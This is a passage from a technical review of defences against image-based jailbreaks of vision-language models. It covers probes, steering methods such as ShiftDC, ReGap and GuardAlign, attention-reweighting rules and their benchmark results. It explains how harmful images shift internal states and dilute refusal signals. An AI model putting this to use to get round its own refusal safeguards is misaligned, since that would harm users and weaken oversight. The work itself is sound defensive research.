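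Wang, Ma and colleagues decoded each layer's hidden state into tokens and measured the share that were readable words. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, that share rose steadily only after layer 15. The refusal-word method could therefore miss refusal information that is present in layer 5 but does not decode into readable words.

### Comparing harm in an image with harm in text

Another approach is to present the same harm as text and as an image, and find the layer where the model starts to process the two differently. *Risk Awareness Injection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, comparing image tokens with the embeddings of unsafe words such as "violence" and "weapons", the vectors that represent those words at the language model's input.

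Wang, Chen and colleagues tracked the cosine similarity through the layers of Qwen2-VL for successful and failed attacks. The two groups were close together in the first layers. Similarity then fell, even below zero in some intermediate layers, and by the last layer it was much lower for the successful attacks. They call this risk signal dilution, meaning that the model has learned the unsafe concepts but the image's connection to them weakens with depth.

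However, the successful and failed attacks used different requests, and the harm may have been more obvious in the ones that failed. The decline may also not be specific to images. A word in the text enters the first layer as an embedding, and its hidden state also moves away from that embedding as the layers add context. Tracking a harmful word in the text through the same layers would provide a baseline.

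Their remedy provides better evidence because they tested it in different layers. For each image token that resembles an unsafe word closely enough, they add that word's vector to the token's hidden state, in proportion to the similarity. They do this once, during prefill. In a sweep from layer 0 to layer 28, they measured both the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench and the model's score on MME, a test of visual perception. Adding the vectors in deeper layers damaged perception more, so they settled on layer 0. For Qwen2-VL-7B this reduced the average attack success rate from 49.4% to 4.7%. (A response counted as safe if it contained a refusal phrase, and otherwise a judge model decided.)

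All the models in these experiments had a detailed system prompt that listed categories of harm and told them to refuse. Qwen2-VL-7B still answered about half of the harmful requests. The researchers removed most of those failures by making the harm in the image more prominent, without adjusting attention to the prompt.

Some of the paper's numbers look unreliable. In the MM-SafetyBench results, the attack success rates for four rival defences are fixed fractions of the undefended rate (90%, 92%, 45% and 30%) across harm categories and image types. For DeepSeek-VL-7B, the rates with the paper's own method are also a constant 15.3% of the undefended rate. Separate measurements would almost never produce such constant ratios. The method's rates for Qwen2-VL-7B vary by category, as real measurements should, but they need independent replication.

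### When the image shifts the internal state

In a competing account, an image shifts the model's whole internal state, so the model misjudges harm it would have recognised in text. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* with matched pairs. They had the model describe each image, then replaced the image with the description, which changed the form but kept the content roughly the same.

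In LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, probes in the middle layers separated harmful from harmless text requests with about 90% accuracy. Probes trained and tested on the image versions reached only about 65%. When the researchers applied the text probe to LLaVA's image requests, it labelled 71% of the harmful ones and 95% of the harmless ones as safe, so the image had moved both groups in the same direction.

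The size of this movement predicted whether an attack would succeed. The shift caused by the image had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the direction from harmful to harmless text in successful attacks, and below 0.2 in failed ones. Even a blank image moved the state towards the harmless side.

ShiftDC, their correction, removes only that part of the shift. Let $x_{\text{image}}$ and $x_{\text{text}}$ be the hidden states of the last input token for the two versions of a request, and let $s$ be the direction from harmful to harmless text. The corrected state in a layer is

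$$\hat{x} = x_{\text{image}} - \frac{(x_{\text{image}} - x_{\text{text}}) \cdot s}{\lVert s \rVert^2}\, s.$$

ShiftDC lowered LLaVA's attack success rate from 70.3% to 6.4% on the illegal-activity questions of MM-SafetyBench when the harmful words were written in the image. The rate for the text-only versions was 10.2%, so by this measure refusal recovered completely. However, the measure favours the defence because it counts any response containing "However" as safe.

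Zou and colleagues also varied the layer where the correction begins, always continuing it through layer 32. Starting in the middle layers worked best. Correcting all 32 layers worked worst, and correcting only the last ten also left the attack success rate high. Starting later also meant correcting fewer layers, so the effects of position and quantity can't be separated in this sweep.

*Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) also attributes the problem to a mismatch between the hidden states of images and text in the layers where the safety mechanism becomes active. Its solution is to train the model until the two match, so it does not show where a change without training would work.

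#### Correcting the rest of the shift

In *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) locate the problem in a different part of the shift. They studied three models that accept text, images and audio. For each layer, they computed a refusal direction $r$, the average difference between harmful text requests that the model refused and ones that it answered. They also computed the average shift from text to other kinds of input and subtracted its component along $r$, which leaves a vector $g$ orthogonal to $r$.

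The further inputs had moved along $g$, the harder it was to separate refused inputs from answered ones along $r$, and the more often attacks succeeded. To test whether this movement causes the failures, the researchers subtracted a multiple of $g$ from the hidden states. Because $g$ is orthogonal to $r$, the subtraction doesn't move the states along $r$ in the layer where it is applied. Yet the states moved towards refusal in later layers, and much further for harmful requests than for harmless ones. The information needed for refusal was apparently still present in the models, but the shift along $g$ was preventing its use.

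The ReGap method first makes a trial pass with a weak correction and measures how far the state moves towards refusal. If the state moves far, ReGap applies a stronger correction; otherwise, it applies a milder one. Both corrections act in every layer during prefill, and decoding is unchanged.

ReGap and ShiftDC thus correct largely different parts of the shift. ShiftDC removes the part that makes a request look harmless, while ReGap removes a part that is not directly connected to refusal. The table compares them by the percentage of harmful requests that GPT-5 mini judged to be successful attacks.

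| Model | Test | No defence | ShiftDC | ReGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Omni-SafetyBench, images | 82.1 | 53.0 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | MM-SafetyBench | 76.8 | 46.3 | 14.2 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | Omni-SafetyBench, images | 86.4 | 70.7 | 30.6 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | MM-SafetyBench | 69.8 | 57.6 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | Omni-SafetyBench, images | 83.8 | 54.1 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | MM-SafetyBench | 58.1 | 26.9 | 36.3 |

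ReGap did better than ShiftDC on Omni-SafetyBench, but Guo and colleagues calibrated it on a separate part of that benchmark. On MM-SafetyBench, ShiftDC did better for two of the three models. With ReGap, the largest model still answered about a third to a half of the harmful requests. ReGap barely changed accuracy on general tests, whereas ShiftDC cut Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's score on an audio test from 66.0% to 3.2%.

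### Does the model register the harm?

These accounts lead to different predictions about attention calibration. More attention to the instruction may not help if the model never detects what the image shows, but it might help if the model detects the harm and fails to act on it.

The evidence conflicts even for a single model. Zou and colleagues separated harmful from harmless image requests in LLaVA-1.5-7B with only 65% accuracy. Wang, Ma and colleagues trained a plain probe on the same model's output scores, without applying their remedy, and reached 97.0% on pairs of harmful and harmless requests with a similar layout. The two studies used different requests and read different parts of the model, so both figures may be correct for their own data.

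GuardAlign changes only how the question's tokens attend to the safety prompt. Image tokens that come before the question keep the same hidden states, so calibration can't make the harm in them any clearer. It could even make the harm harder to detect in layers where the question's tokens are still receiving information from the image, because extra attention to the safety prompt leaves less for the image.

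A plausible range would therefore begin after the model has read the image and end before it writes the refusal. For a 32-layer model, that might be roughly layers 15 to 24, judging by where the hidden states in MiniGPT-v2 separated and where Weng and colleagues' models wrote most of their refusal. This is a guess based on different models, and the interventions researchers have tried also point to other layers.

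| Study | Change | Layers chosen or most effective |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Chen and colleagues | Adds unsafe-word vectors to image tokens | Layer 0 |
| Wang, Ma and colleagues | Projects hidden states onto those of a later layer | 13 or 17 |
| Zou and colleagues | Removes the shift towards "harmless" | From the middle to the last |
| Guo and colleagues | Removes the shift orthogonal to refusal | All layers |

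None of these methods changes attention scores. Adding a vector for "weapons" may work best in layer 0 because every later layer can then use it, but increasing attention to a safety prompt in layer 0 might have no effect.

Over-refusal can help show which account is right. Zou and colleagues found that a defensive prompt moved hidden states towards the harmful side in most layers, for both harmless and harmful requests. If the model can't distinguish the two kinds of request, calibration that strengthens such a prompt could still offset the shift caused by the image, but refusals would rise for both. If the model detects the harm, refusals should rise mainly for harmful requests.

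A tester can also check this request by request, using a probe trained on text versions to separate the harmful image requests it detects from those it misses. If calibration reduces unsafe responses only among the detected requests, the model must represent the harm in the others more clearly before a stronger instruction can help.

### Sweeping bands of layers

The tester should choose the layers for attention calibration by running a sweep that uses attention calibration itself. The tester first divides the requests into a selection set and a test set. Each set contains harmful requests, some with the harm in the image and others with it in the text, and harmless requests, including some that look harmful. The safety prompt, its position and the response length limit stay fixed throughout.

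The bands should all have the same width, which avoids the problem in Zou and colleagues' sweep. In a 32-layer model, bands of eight layers that start every four layers give seven settings: 1 to 8, 5 to 12, and so on up to 25 to 32. For each band, the tester runs the model on the selection set and records the unsafe response rate on the harmful requests and the over-refusal rate on the harmless ones. A run without calibration is the baseline. Another control run applies the same increase in attention to a neutral sentence of the same length as the safety prompt.

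The same calibration strength can have very different effects in different layers. Doubling $e^{s}$ for the safety prompt's tokens raises their share of attention from 1% to about 2%, or from 20% to 33%. Since attention to the safety prompt fell with depth in GuardAlign's plot, a fixed strength would probably favour early bands. The tester can adjust the strength in each band until the average share rises by the same amount, or try several strengths in every band.

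A band can easily score best by chance. With 265 harmful requests and a true unsafe response rate of 30%, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points. If all seven bands were equally good and their errors independent, the best would still show a rate of about 26%. The real bias is smaller because every band is tested on the same requests, but it grows with the number of strengths the tester tries. The tester should therefore set the rule for choosing a band before the sweep, for example the lowest unsafe response rate among bands that raise over-refusal by no more than two percentage points, and then run the chosen band only once on the test set.

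Researchers have to repeat the sweep for each model, since layer 15 may have a different function in one model than in another. The published result should include both rates for every band, not only the best one. A vague instruction such as "the middle layers" does little harm if the curve is flat, but a slightly wrong guess at the range could lose most of the benefit if the curve has a narrow dip.

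## Raising attention to the safety prompt: the GuardAlign procedure

GuardAlign blanks the parts of an image that resemble unsafe content, adds a safety prompt to the user's request, and amplifies attention to that prompt in the model's middle layers. It does not change the model's parameters. In this section, "safety signal" means the attention from the question's tokens to the safety prompt.

### Blanking parts of the image

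GuardAlign replaces ETA's simpler image check. ETA uses CLIP to compare the whole image with a single text listing common kinds of unsafe content, and flags the image if the two are similar enough. A small harmful detail can get lost in this comparison, so GuardAlign cuts the image into patches and scores each one separately.

GuardAlign scores the patches with optimal transport, a way of measuring how far apart two collections are. Each patch is like a pile of earth, and each text about unsafe content is like a hole to fill. The cost of moving earth from a patch to a text is 1 minus their cosine similarity in CLIP, so it is lower when the two are more similar. An algorithm looks for the lowest-cost way to fill all the holes, and a patch's score is the cost of moving its own pile. If the score is 0.42 or lower, GuardAlign treats the patch as unsafe and blanks it before the image reaches the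 model.

The texts are ten questions for each of eight categories, and many describe nothing unsafe. The questions in the "physical" category are about lighting and image resolution, among other things. Another category is political content, so GuardAlign might blank part of a harmless photograph of an election rally.

The score also depends on a patch's weight, which Zhu and colleagues set higher for patches that CLIP classifies with more certainty. Their formula gives a heavier patch a higher score, which makes it harder to blank than a lighter patch that resembles the unsafe texts equally well. Dividing each score by the patch's weight would remove this side effect.

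Optimal transport separated safe image patches from unsafe ones much better than plain cosine similarity did. The divergence between the two groups' scores was 12.49 with optimal transport and 1.12 with cosine similarity. Zhu and colleagues also present a proof that optimal transport never misclassifies more patches than cosine similarity, but in the last step they wrongly treat an upper bound on cosine similarity's error, which comes from Chebyshev's inequality, as a lower bound.

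Blanking can make a harmful request harmless by removing what made it harmful. Measuring the effect of attention calibration therefore requires either leaving out blanking or comparing results with and without calibration while blanking is used in both cases. Blanking also leaves the number of image tokens unchanged, and in tests by Zou and colleagues, even an empty image shifted the model's internal state towards "harmless".

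### Multiplying the attention scores

For head $h$ in layer $l$, let $Z_{l,h}$ be the table of attention scores, with one row for each token that attends and one column for each token it attends to. The attention weights are then

$$A_{l,h} = \mathrm{softmax}(Z_{l,h}).$$

In the selected layers, Zhu and colleagues replace the scores with

$$\hat{Z}_{l,h} = Z_{l,h} + \gamma\, M^{\mathrm{pref}}_{l,h} \circ Z_{l,h}.$$

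Here $\gamma$ is the calibration strength, and $\circ$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. The mask $M^{\mathrm{pref}}_{l,h}$, a table of the same size, determines which scores change. ("Pref" stands for the safety prefix, GuardAlign's name for the safety prompt.) Softmax then turns $\hat{Z}_{l,h}$ into new attention weights.

Let $T$ be the positions of the instruction tokens, meaning the user's question, and $P$ the positions of the safety prompt's tokens. If the mask is a yes-or-no selector, it is

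$$M^{\mathrm{pref}}_{l,h}(i,j) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \in T,\ j \in P \text{ and } q_i \cdot k_j > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $q_i$ is the query of token $i$ and $k_j$ is the key of token $j$. The rule then multiplies a selected score by $1+\gamma$ and leaves all other scores alone.

Suppose one question token can attend to four keys. The safety prompt's key has a score of 1.0, and the others have scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5. The safety prompt's share of attention is

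$$\frac{e^{1.0}}{e^{1.0}+e^{2.0}+e^{1.5}+e^{0.5}} = \frac{2.72}{16.24} = 16.7\%.$$

Multiplying the safety prompt's score by 1.2 raises its share to 19.7%, and multiplying the score by 2.2 raises the share to 40.0%. Each of the three other keys loses 3.6% of its weight in the first case and 28.0% in the second.

#### Why the sign matters

Multiplying a negative score by a factor greater than 1 makes it more negative. If the safety prompt's key had a score of −1.0 in the same example, its share of attention would be 2.6%. Multiplying the score by 2.2 would give −2.2 and cut the share to 0.8%, when the method is meant to raise it. GuardAlign therefore amplifies only positive scores.

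This restriction prevents harm, but it also leaves negative scores unchanged, so the rule doesn't help a question token whose low attention to the safety prompt comes from those scores. Before testing whether calibration makes a model safer, a tester should count how many of the selected scores are positive in each layer. If only a few are, a weak result is little evidence about attention calibration in general.

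The zero point is also somewhat arbitrary. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 3 to all four scores in the example leaves every weight unchanged. The safety prompt's score is then 4.0 instead of 1.0, and multiplying it by 1.2 raises the share from 16.7% to 30.9%, not 19.7%. Subtracting 1.5 from all four scores makes the safety prompt's score negative, and the rule no longer changes anything. The same setting can therefore have a strong effect in one head and none in another, even if both heads start with identical attention weights. (Adding a constant to the score instead of multiplying it avoids this problem.)

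A real safety prompt has several dozen tokens, and the rule raises the highest scores the most. With a multiplier of 1.2, a score of 4.0 rises by 0.8, which multiplies $e^s$ by 2.2, while a score of 0.5 rises by 0.1, which multiplies $e^s$ by 1.1. If one of the safety prompt's tokens is an attention sink, much of the added attention could go to a token that carries no information about safety.

### What the mask and the strength mean

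The published definition leaves two things open, and the choice makes a large difference. One is the mask. Its definition refers to the match between query and key, so the mask could contain that match itself instead of a 1. An entry would then be the raw product $q_i \cdot k_j$ wherever the product is positive. Because the raw product equals $\sqrt{d_k}$ times the attention score $s$, where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, the new score would be

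$$\hat{s} = s + \gamma\sqrt{d_k}\,s^2.$$

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 128-dimensional attention heads, and $\sqrt{128}$ is about 11.3. At a strength of 1.2, an attention score of 1.0 becomes 14.6, which gives the safety prompt nearly all the attention.

The strength of the amplification is also unclear. Zhu and colleagues use $\gamma = 1.2$ and call it an amplification coefficient, which suggests multiplying the score by 1.2. But the formula adds $\gamma$ times the score to the original score, so taken literally it multiplies the score by 2.2.

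| Reading | New score | Safety prompt | Key with 2.0 | Key with 1.5 | Key with 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 1.0 | 16.7% | 45.5% | 27.6% | 10.2% |
| Selector, 1.2 times the score | 1.2 | 19.7% | 43.9% | 26.6% | 9.8% |
| Selector, 2.2 times the score | 2.2 | 40.0% | 32.8% | 19.9% | 7.3% |
| Raw product in the mask | 14.6 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

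Released code would settle both questions, but Zhu and colleagues don't seem to have published any. Their reproducibility statement refers readers to the descriptions in the paper and its appendix.

GuardAlign tested strengths from 1.05 to 1.25, and the unsafe response rate hardly changed. This is expected if the mask contains the raw product, because the safety prompt in the example would then get over 99.99% of the attention at either end of the range. But the rate would also stay flat if the calibration had little effect at any of these strengths.

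The raw-product reading has a more serious problem. Under it, the question's tokens would give nearly all their attention to the safety prompt in several layers, leaving little for the image. Yet GuardAlign was slightly more accurate than ETA on VQAv2, a set of ordinary questions about images. This doesn't rule the reading out, because the tokens could still draw on the image in other layers, but it makes the selector more plausible.

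### A rule first used for images

The selector also appears in an earlier method with almost the same formula. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *ClearSight*, wanted vision-language models to stop describing objects that aren't in the image, an error known as object hallucination. They thought the models paid too little attention to the image, so they amplified the scores from the question's tokens to the image tokens:

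$$\hat{Z}_{l,h} = Z_{l,h} + \alpha\, M^{\mathrm{enh}}_{l,h} \circ Z_{l,h} - \beta\, M^{\mathrm{sup}}_{l,h} \circ Z_{l,h}.$$

The mask $M^{\mathrm{enh}}$ is 1 where a question token attends to an image token and 0 elsewhere. The mask $M^{\mathrm{sup}}$ marks attention from question tokens to the system prompt in the same way, and the rule reduces that attention. Yin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.15 and $\beta$ to 0.1, so they multiplied scores for the image by 1.15 and scores for the system prompt by 0.9.

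GuardAlign's rule looks like the amplifying half of this formula with the safety prompt in place of the image. Both methods act on the middle layers, and both papers give the same reason, that image and text are combined there. GuardAlign's first author, Xingyu Zhu, also knew the earlier method, having used it as a baseline in *Look Carefully* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on hallucination from the same month. GuardAlign's rule was probably derived from *ClearSight*, but this is an inference because GuardAlign does not cite that paper.

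If GuardAlign does derive from *ClearSight*, that favours the selector and a multiplier of 1.2. In *ClearSight*, amplification reduced hallucination for values of $\alpha$ up to 0.25, and performance declined above that. Those values correspond to multipliers between 1 and 1.25, a range that includes all the strengths Zhu and colleagues tried (1.05 to 1.25). Read literally, GuardAlign's strength of 1.2 would be nearly five times the value above which performance declined in *ClearSight*. That comparison isn't decisive, because a safety prompt has far fewer tokens than an image and might tolerate a larger multiplier.

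*ClearSight* does not check the sign of a score before adjusting it, so its rule lowers attention to the image when an image token's score is negative and raises attention to the system prompt when the prompt's score is negative. GuardAlign corrects this by restricting its adjustment to positive matches.

#### The evidence for the middle layers

Yin and colleagues had measured where LLaVA-1.5-7B uses the image. On 500 examples from POPE, a test that asks whether a given object is in a picture, they multiplied each attention weight by the sensitivity of the model's error to that weight:

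$$I_l = \left|\sum_h A_{l,h} \circ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{l,h}}\right|,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a measure of the model's error. A large entry means that changing this attention weight would noticeably change the answer. Attention from the question's tokens to the image tokens mattered most in roughly layers 8 to 15, and the method changes the layers strictly between those two.

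This is good evidence about which layers pass information from the image to the question's tokens, but it doesn't show which layers do the same for a safety prompt. It may even be a reason to avoid the same layers, because extra attention to the safety prompt in layers 9 to 14 would reduce attention to the image just when the question's tokens are drawing information from it. The range suggested in the previous section, roughly layers 15 to 24, begins where *ClearSight*'s ends.

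The two methods also treat text differently. Yin and colleagues found that in the middle layers the question's tokens gave much more attention to the system prompt than to the image, and they reduced the attention to the system prompt. If a safety prompt is part of the system prompt, *ClearSight* weakens the attention to it that GuardAlign strengthens. *Look Carefully* describes attention as shifting towards text in deeper layers, whereas GuardAlign's diagnosis is that attention to the safety prompt, which is text, declines with depth. Both can be true if other text, such as an attention sink at the start of the input, receives the attention that the safety prompt loses.

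#### Heads and models

*ClearSight* changes only half the heads in each layer, those that already attend most to the image. Changing all the heads left LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE score about the same (89.9 against 89.8) but lowered its score for describing unfamiliar objects from 78.8 to 76.4. GuardAlign's formula does not select heads. Selecting those that attend most to the safety prompt would be an easy addition, and the *ClearSight* result suggests that it might preserve more of the model's general ability.

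A setting that works for one model may not work for another. When Zhu, Zhao and colleagues ran the *ClearSight* method on three models, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 22.0% to 20.4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 13.0% to 11.6% for GLM-4V-9B, but rose from 20.0% to 20.6% for Qwen-VL-Chat. These captions had at most 64 tokens, so the results are limited evidence about long responses.

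### Which tokens read the safety prompt

GuardAlign's mask selects rows that belong to the question. The model computes these rows together during prefill. During decoding, the model computes one new row per step, for the token it has just generated. That token isn't part of the question, so its row of the mask contains only zeros and its attention scores don't change.

As printed, the procedure calibrates attention before the model writes its first word and does not repeat the amplification as the response grows. Any lasting effect must come through the keys and values that the model stores for the question's tokens in the layers above the calibrated ones.

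That fits poorly with Zhu and colleagues' aim of keeping the safety signal active throughout generation. If response tokens attend less to the safety prompt as generation proceeds, the direct remedy is to change how those tokens attend to it. Xiang's experiment, which slowed the loss of a prompt's influence, did this by applying the bias to the tokens after the prompt, at every position. The experiment therefore supports GuardAlign less strongly than it first appears to.

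The indirect route may still work if the question's tokens can hold a safety instruction the way they held a description of the image in *What's in the Image?*. But the response's attention to the question can also fade. If a model spread its attention equally over all tokens, a 60-token question in a 676-token input would receive 8.9% of it at the start of the response and 5.1% after 500 tokens.

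The effect of calibration also depends on where the question is taken to end. Chat models usually place a few template tokens between the user's question and the response, and the last of them produces the first word of the response. Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states at those tokens reflect whether the model is about to refuse. Calibration acts directly on the choice of the first word if $T$ includes the template tokens, and only indirectly otherwise. GuardAlign's description of "instruction tokens" doesn't specify whether they are included.

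A tester can distinguish these possibilities by running the calibration with amplified rows for the question's tokens, the response's tokens, or both, while keeping the layers, multiplier and safety prompt the same. If amplifying only the question's rows prevents as many reversals after "However" as amplifying both, the stored states carry enough of the instruction. If amplifying the response's rows prevents many more, the printed formula omits the more useful part. The implementation behind GuardAlign's results may have included the response's tokens, in which case the formula is incomplete.

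### Where the safety prompt has to stand

The position of the safety prompt is also a problem. The published prompt includes the instruction "Answer the above QUESTION in a HARMLESS, ETHICAL, LEGAL, and RESPONSIBLE manner". The word "above" makes sense only if the question comes first, but causal attention then sets the question tokens' scores for the safety prompt to minus infinity, so multiplying them by 1.2 has no effect.

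| Position of the safety prompt | Can the question's tokens attend to it? | Effect of the printed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before the question | Yes | Raises attention where scores are positive |
| After the question | No | None |
| At the start of the response | No | None |

The last row describes the phrase that Ding and colleagues added to the start of the response in ETA, where only the rest of the response can attend to it. GuardAlign keeps the phrase but moves it into the input, where the model does not have to follow it.

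Zhu and colleagues say they prepend the safety prompt, so the most likely explanation is that it came first and referred to "the above QUESTION" with no question above it. The model might still have interpreted the instruction correctly, but the mismatch could also have weakened the instruction and therefore the baseline that calibration had to improve on. Alternatively, the safety prompt came last and the implementation amplified attention from template or response tokens, which would contradict the formula.

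*Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids the mismatch with a similar prompt, placed before the question, that asks the model to "answer the following question in a HARMLESS and ETHICAL way". Its method, ECSO, lets the model respond normally and then asks it whether the response is harmful. If the answer is yes, ECSO replaces the image with a caption and asks the question again with the safety wording added.

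On MM-SafetyBench, LLaVA-1.5-7B with ECSO had an average harmless rate of 86.4% on generated images with harmful captions, compared with 81.9% for the same requests as plain text without ECSO. Gou and colleagues attribute this advantage to the words "HARMLESS and ETHICAL". They may be right, but ECSO also gives the model a second attempt when it flags its first response as harmful, while the plain-text requests had only one attempt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

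Putting the safety prompt before both the image and the question has its own drawback, because the prompt's keys and values are then the same for every request. Calibration makes the question's tokens attend more strongly to this fixed instruction, whether the request is harmful or harmless. Any difference in how the model treats the two must come from the question's own queries or from how later layers process the result.

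The simplest consistent way to replicate GuardAlign is to put the safety prompt before the question, change "above" to "following", and multiply positive scores by 1.2. Running this version with and without calibration, then repeating both runs with the original wording, would show how much of the improvement comes from the changed word alone. If much of it does, the safety prompt was failing partly because it was badly phrased, and extra attention would have been compensating for that.

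## Other rules for reweighting attention and what they cost

GuardAlign multiplies the safety prompt's attention scores, so its effect depends on the sign and size of each score. Most of the other rules avoid this dependence by raising all the attention weights on a chosen text by the same factor. Researchers developed them for text-only models and mostly for ordinary instructions, such as a required output format, so their value for a safety prompt next to an image is partly inferred. In this section, "safety signal" means the safety prompt's share of attention.

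### Four ways to set one factor

Let $\pi$ be the safety prompt's share in one head, for one attending token. If a rule multiplies $e^{s}$ by $c$ for each of the prompt's tokens and changes nothing else, the new share is

$$\pi' = \frac{c\,\pi}{1-\pi+c\,\pi}.$$

Tripling $e^{s}$ raises a 5% share of attention to 13.6% rather than 15%, because the weights must still sum to one. Multiplying $e^{s}$ by $c$ is the same as adding $\ln c$ to the score $s$. The four rules below differ mainly in how they set $c$.

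PASTA, the oldest, works from the other side. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, scale down the weights of everything outside the chosen text $S$:

$$a'_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{C_i}\ \text{ if } j \in S, \qquad a'_{ij} = \frac{\alpha\,a_{ij}}{C_i}\ \text{ otherwise,}$$

where $C_i$ makes the weights sum to one. This amounts to $c = 1/\alpha$. They set $\alpha$ to 0.01, so $c$ is 100 and a share of 5% becomes 84%. PASTA does this only in selected heads.

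Li and colleagues followed in 2024 with split-softmax, the remedy they drew from their measurements of attention to a system prompt. It raises the share to a power $k$ between 0 and 1 and shrinks all other weights to fit:

$$\pi' = \pi^{k}.$$

With $k = 0.8$, a share of 5% becomes 9.1%. A smaller $k$ gives a stronger boost.

SpotLight starts from a target share $\psi$. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, leave a head alone if the chosen text already has that share. Otherwise they add

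$$b = \ln\frac{\psi}{\pi}$$

to the text's scores, separately for every attending token in every head. Later papers describe the target as a guaranteed minimum, but the formula falls short of it. With a target of 30% and a share of 5%, $c$ is 6 and the new share is 24%. Venkateswaran and Contractor prove that the result lies between $\psi/(1+\psi)$ and $\psi$, which is 23.1% to 30% here. Reaching exactly 30% would take a factor of 8.1.

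InstABoost is the simplest. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, add the same constant $B$ to the instruction's scores in every head and layer:

$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + B \quad \text{if } j \in S,$$

so $c = e^{B}$ whatever the current share.

The table shows the effect of each rule on three starting shares. The 2.5% column represents the same prompt after the text has doubled in length, if attention is spread equally. The last column represents a head that gives the prompt almost no attention.

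| Rule | From 5% | From 2.5% | From 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstABoost, $e^{B}=3$ | 13.6% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| PASTA, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 84.0% | 71.9% | 9.1% |
| Split-softmax, $k = 0.8$ | 9.1% | 5.2% | 0.4% |
| SpotLight, target 30% | 24.0% | 23.5% | 23.1% |

Only SpotLight offsets a growing context almost completely. Split-softmax offsets a little of it, since halving the original share lowers the new one by 43%. A fixed factor gives a constant boost, so the boosted share still falls as the text gets longer. (PASTA's share falls more slowly only because its factor is so large that the share is already near its ceiling.)

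The theory that Guardieiro and colleagues offer for InstABoost points the same way. They model instruction following as a contest between $m$ if-then rules from the instruction and $k$ competing rules from the rest of the text. For two of the three kinds of failure they study, the boost raises the strength that a competing rule needs to override the instruction by a factor of

$$\frac{m\,e^{B}+k}{m+k}.$$

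With $e^{B} = 3$ and five instruction rules, this is 1.4 against 20 competing rules and 1.05 against 200. In the model, every generation step adds a competing rule, so a fixed boost protects the instructions less as the response gets longer. Real instructions are rarely simple if-then rules, but the same conclusion follows from the arithmetic of attention shares without that assumption.

The last column of the table shows SpotLight's drawback. A head that gives the prompt 0.1% of its attention may have another function, such as tracking grammar or processing the image. SpotLight multiplies the prompt's weights in that head by 300, whereas InstABoost barely changes the head.

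All four rules preserve the proportions among the prompt's own tokens, which can waste much of the boost. If the prompt receives 5% of the attention and a sink inside it takes 4 of those 5 percentage points, tripling raises the share of the remaining words only from 1% to 2.7%. These rules should therefore leave sinks out of $S$ too.

### What comparisons on ordinary instructions found

PASTA's first results are dated because they come from GPT-J and the original LLaMA-7B. On four tasks, including writing an answer in JSON format and replacing pronouns, LLaMA-7B averaged 67.3 with a plain prompt and 73.5 with three worked examples. With PASTA, it averaged 85.9 when the search for attention heads to reweight excluded the task being tested, and 95.5 when the search included that task.

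One side effect is not visible in the averages. With heads chosen on all four tasks, GPT-J wrote valid JSON in 91.5% of cases, up from 28.8%, but the share of outputs with the correct occupation inside the JSON fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. The model followed the emphasised instruction better but made worse use of the biography it was meant to read.

Later comparisons were less favourable to PASTA. Venkateswaran and Contractor tested seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on IFEval, a set of prompts with checkable instructions such as a minimum length. Llama 3.1 8B followed all the instructions in 42% of prompts without steering, 44% with PASTA and 51% with SpotLight. SpotLight scored highest on every model, and PASTA slightly lowered Mistral 7B's score.

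Split-softmax has had less scrutiny, and the later comparisons described here do not include it. Li and colleagues report that it gives a better trade-off between following the system prompt and general performance than two alternatives: repeating the system prompt before each user message, and running the model with and without the system prompt and amplifying the difference.

Guardieiro and colleagues compared the three other rules on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of responses that met each task's criterion.

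| Task type | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing an emotion | 69.3 | 82.3 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| Adopting a persona | 86.0 | 88.5 | 79.0 | 92.5 |
| Answering factual questions | 62.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 62.5 |
| Avoiding toxic text | 64.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |

Extra attention to the instruction helped with style and persona but not with facts, where success depends on the question. The comparison somewhat favours SpotLight and InstABoost, because the researchers tuned the strength of both but kept PASTA's at 0.01.

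#### Does the choice of heads matter?

Zhang and colleagues found that steering a selection of heads worked better than steering all of them, with 50 to 100 of the 1,024 heads working best for LLaMA-7B. For SpotLight on Llama 3.1 8B, however, Venkateswaran and Contractor found that steering every head in every layer worked best. Steering a single layer, or a single head in one layer, gave erratic results that were often worse than no steering.

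The strength of the boost may explain the disagreement. PASTA multiplies weights by 100, which could ruin a model if applied everywhere. Venkateswaran and Contractor used a target of 10%, which only doubles the weights of a text with a 5% share. A mild boost in all layers might therefore be a reasonable alternative to GuardAlign's boost in the middle layers, and is worth adding to the sweep described earlier.

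Venkateswaran and Contractor also report that biasing attention scores before softmax works better than rescaling the weights afterward to reach the target, especially when the target is high. They attribute this to the abrupt changes that rescaling causes. But if the rescaled weights sum to one, the two operations differ only in strength. For example, when the initial share of attention is 5% and the target is 50%, rescaling raises the share to 50%, while SpotLight's bias raises it to 34.5%. The bias may therefore have worked better because its boost was milder.

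### Editing the keys instead of the weights

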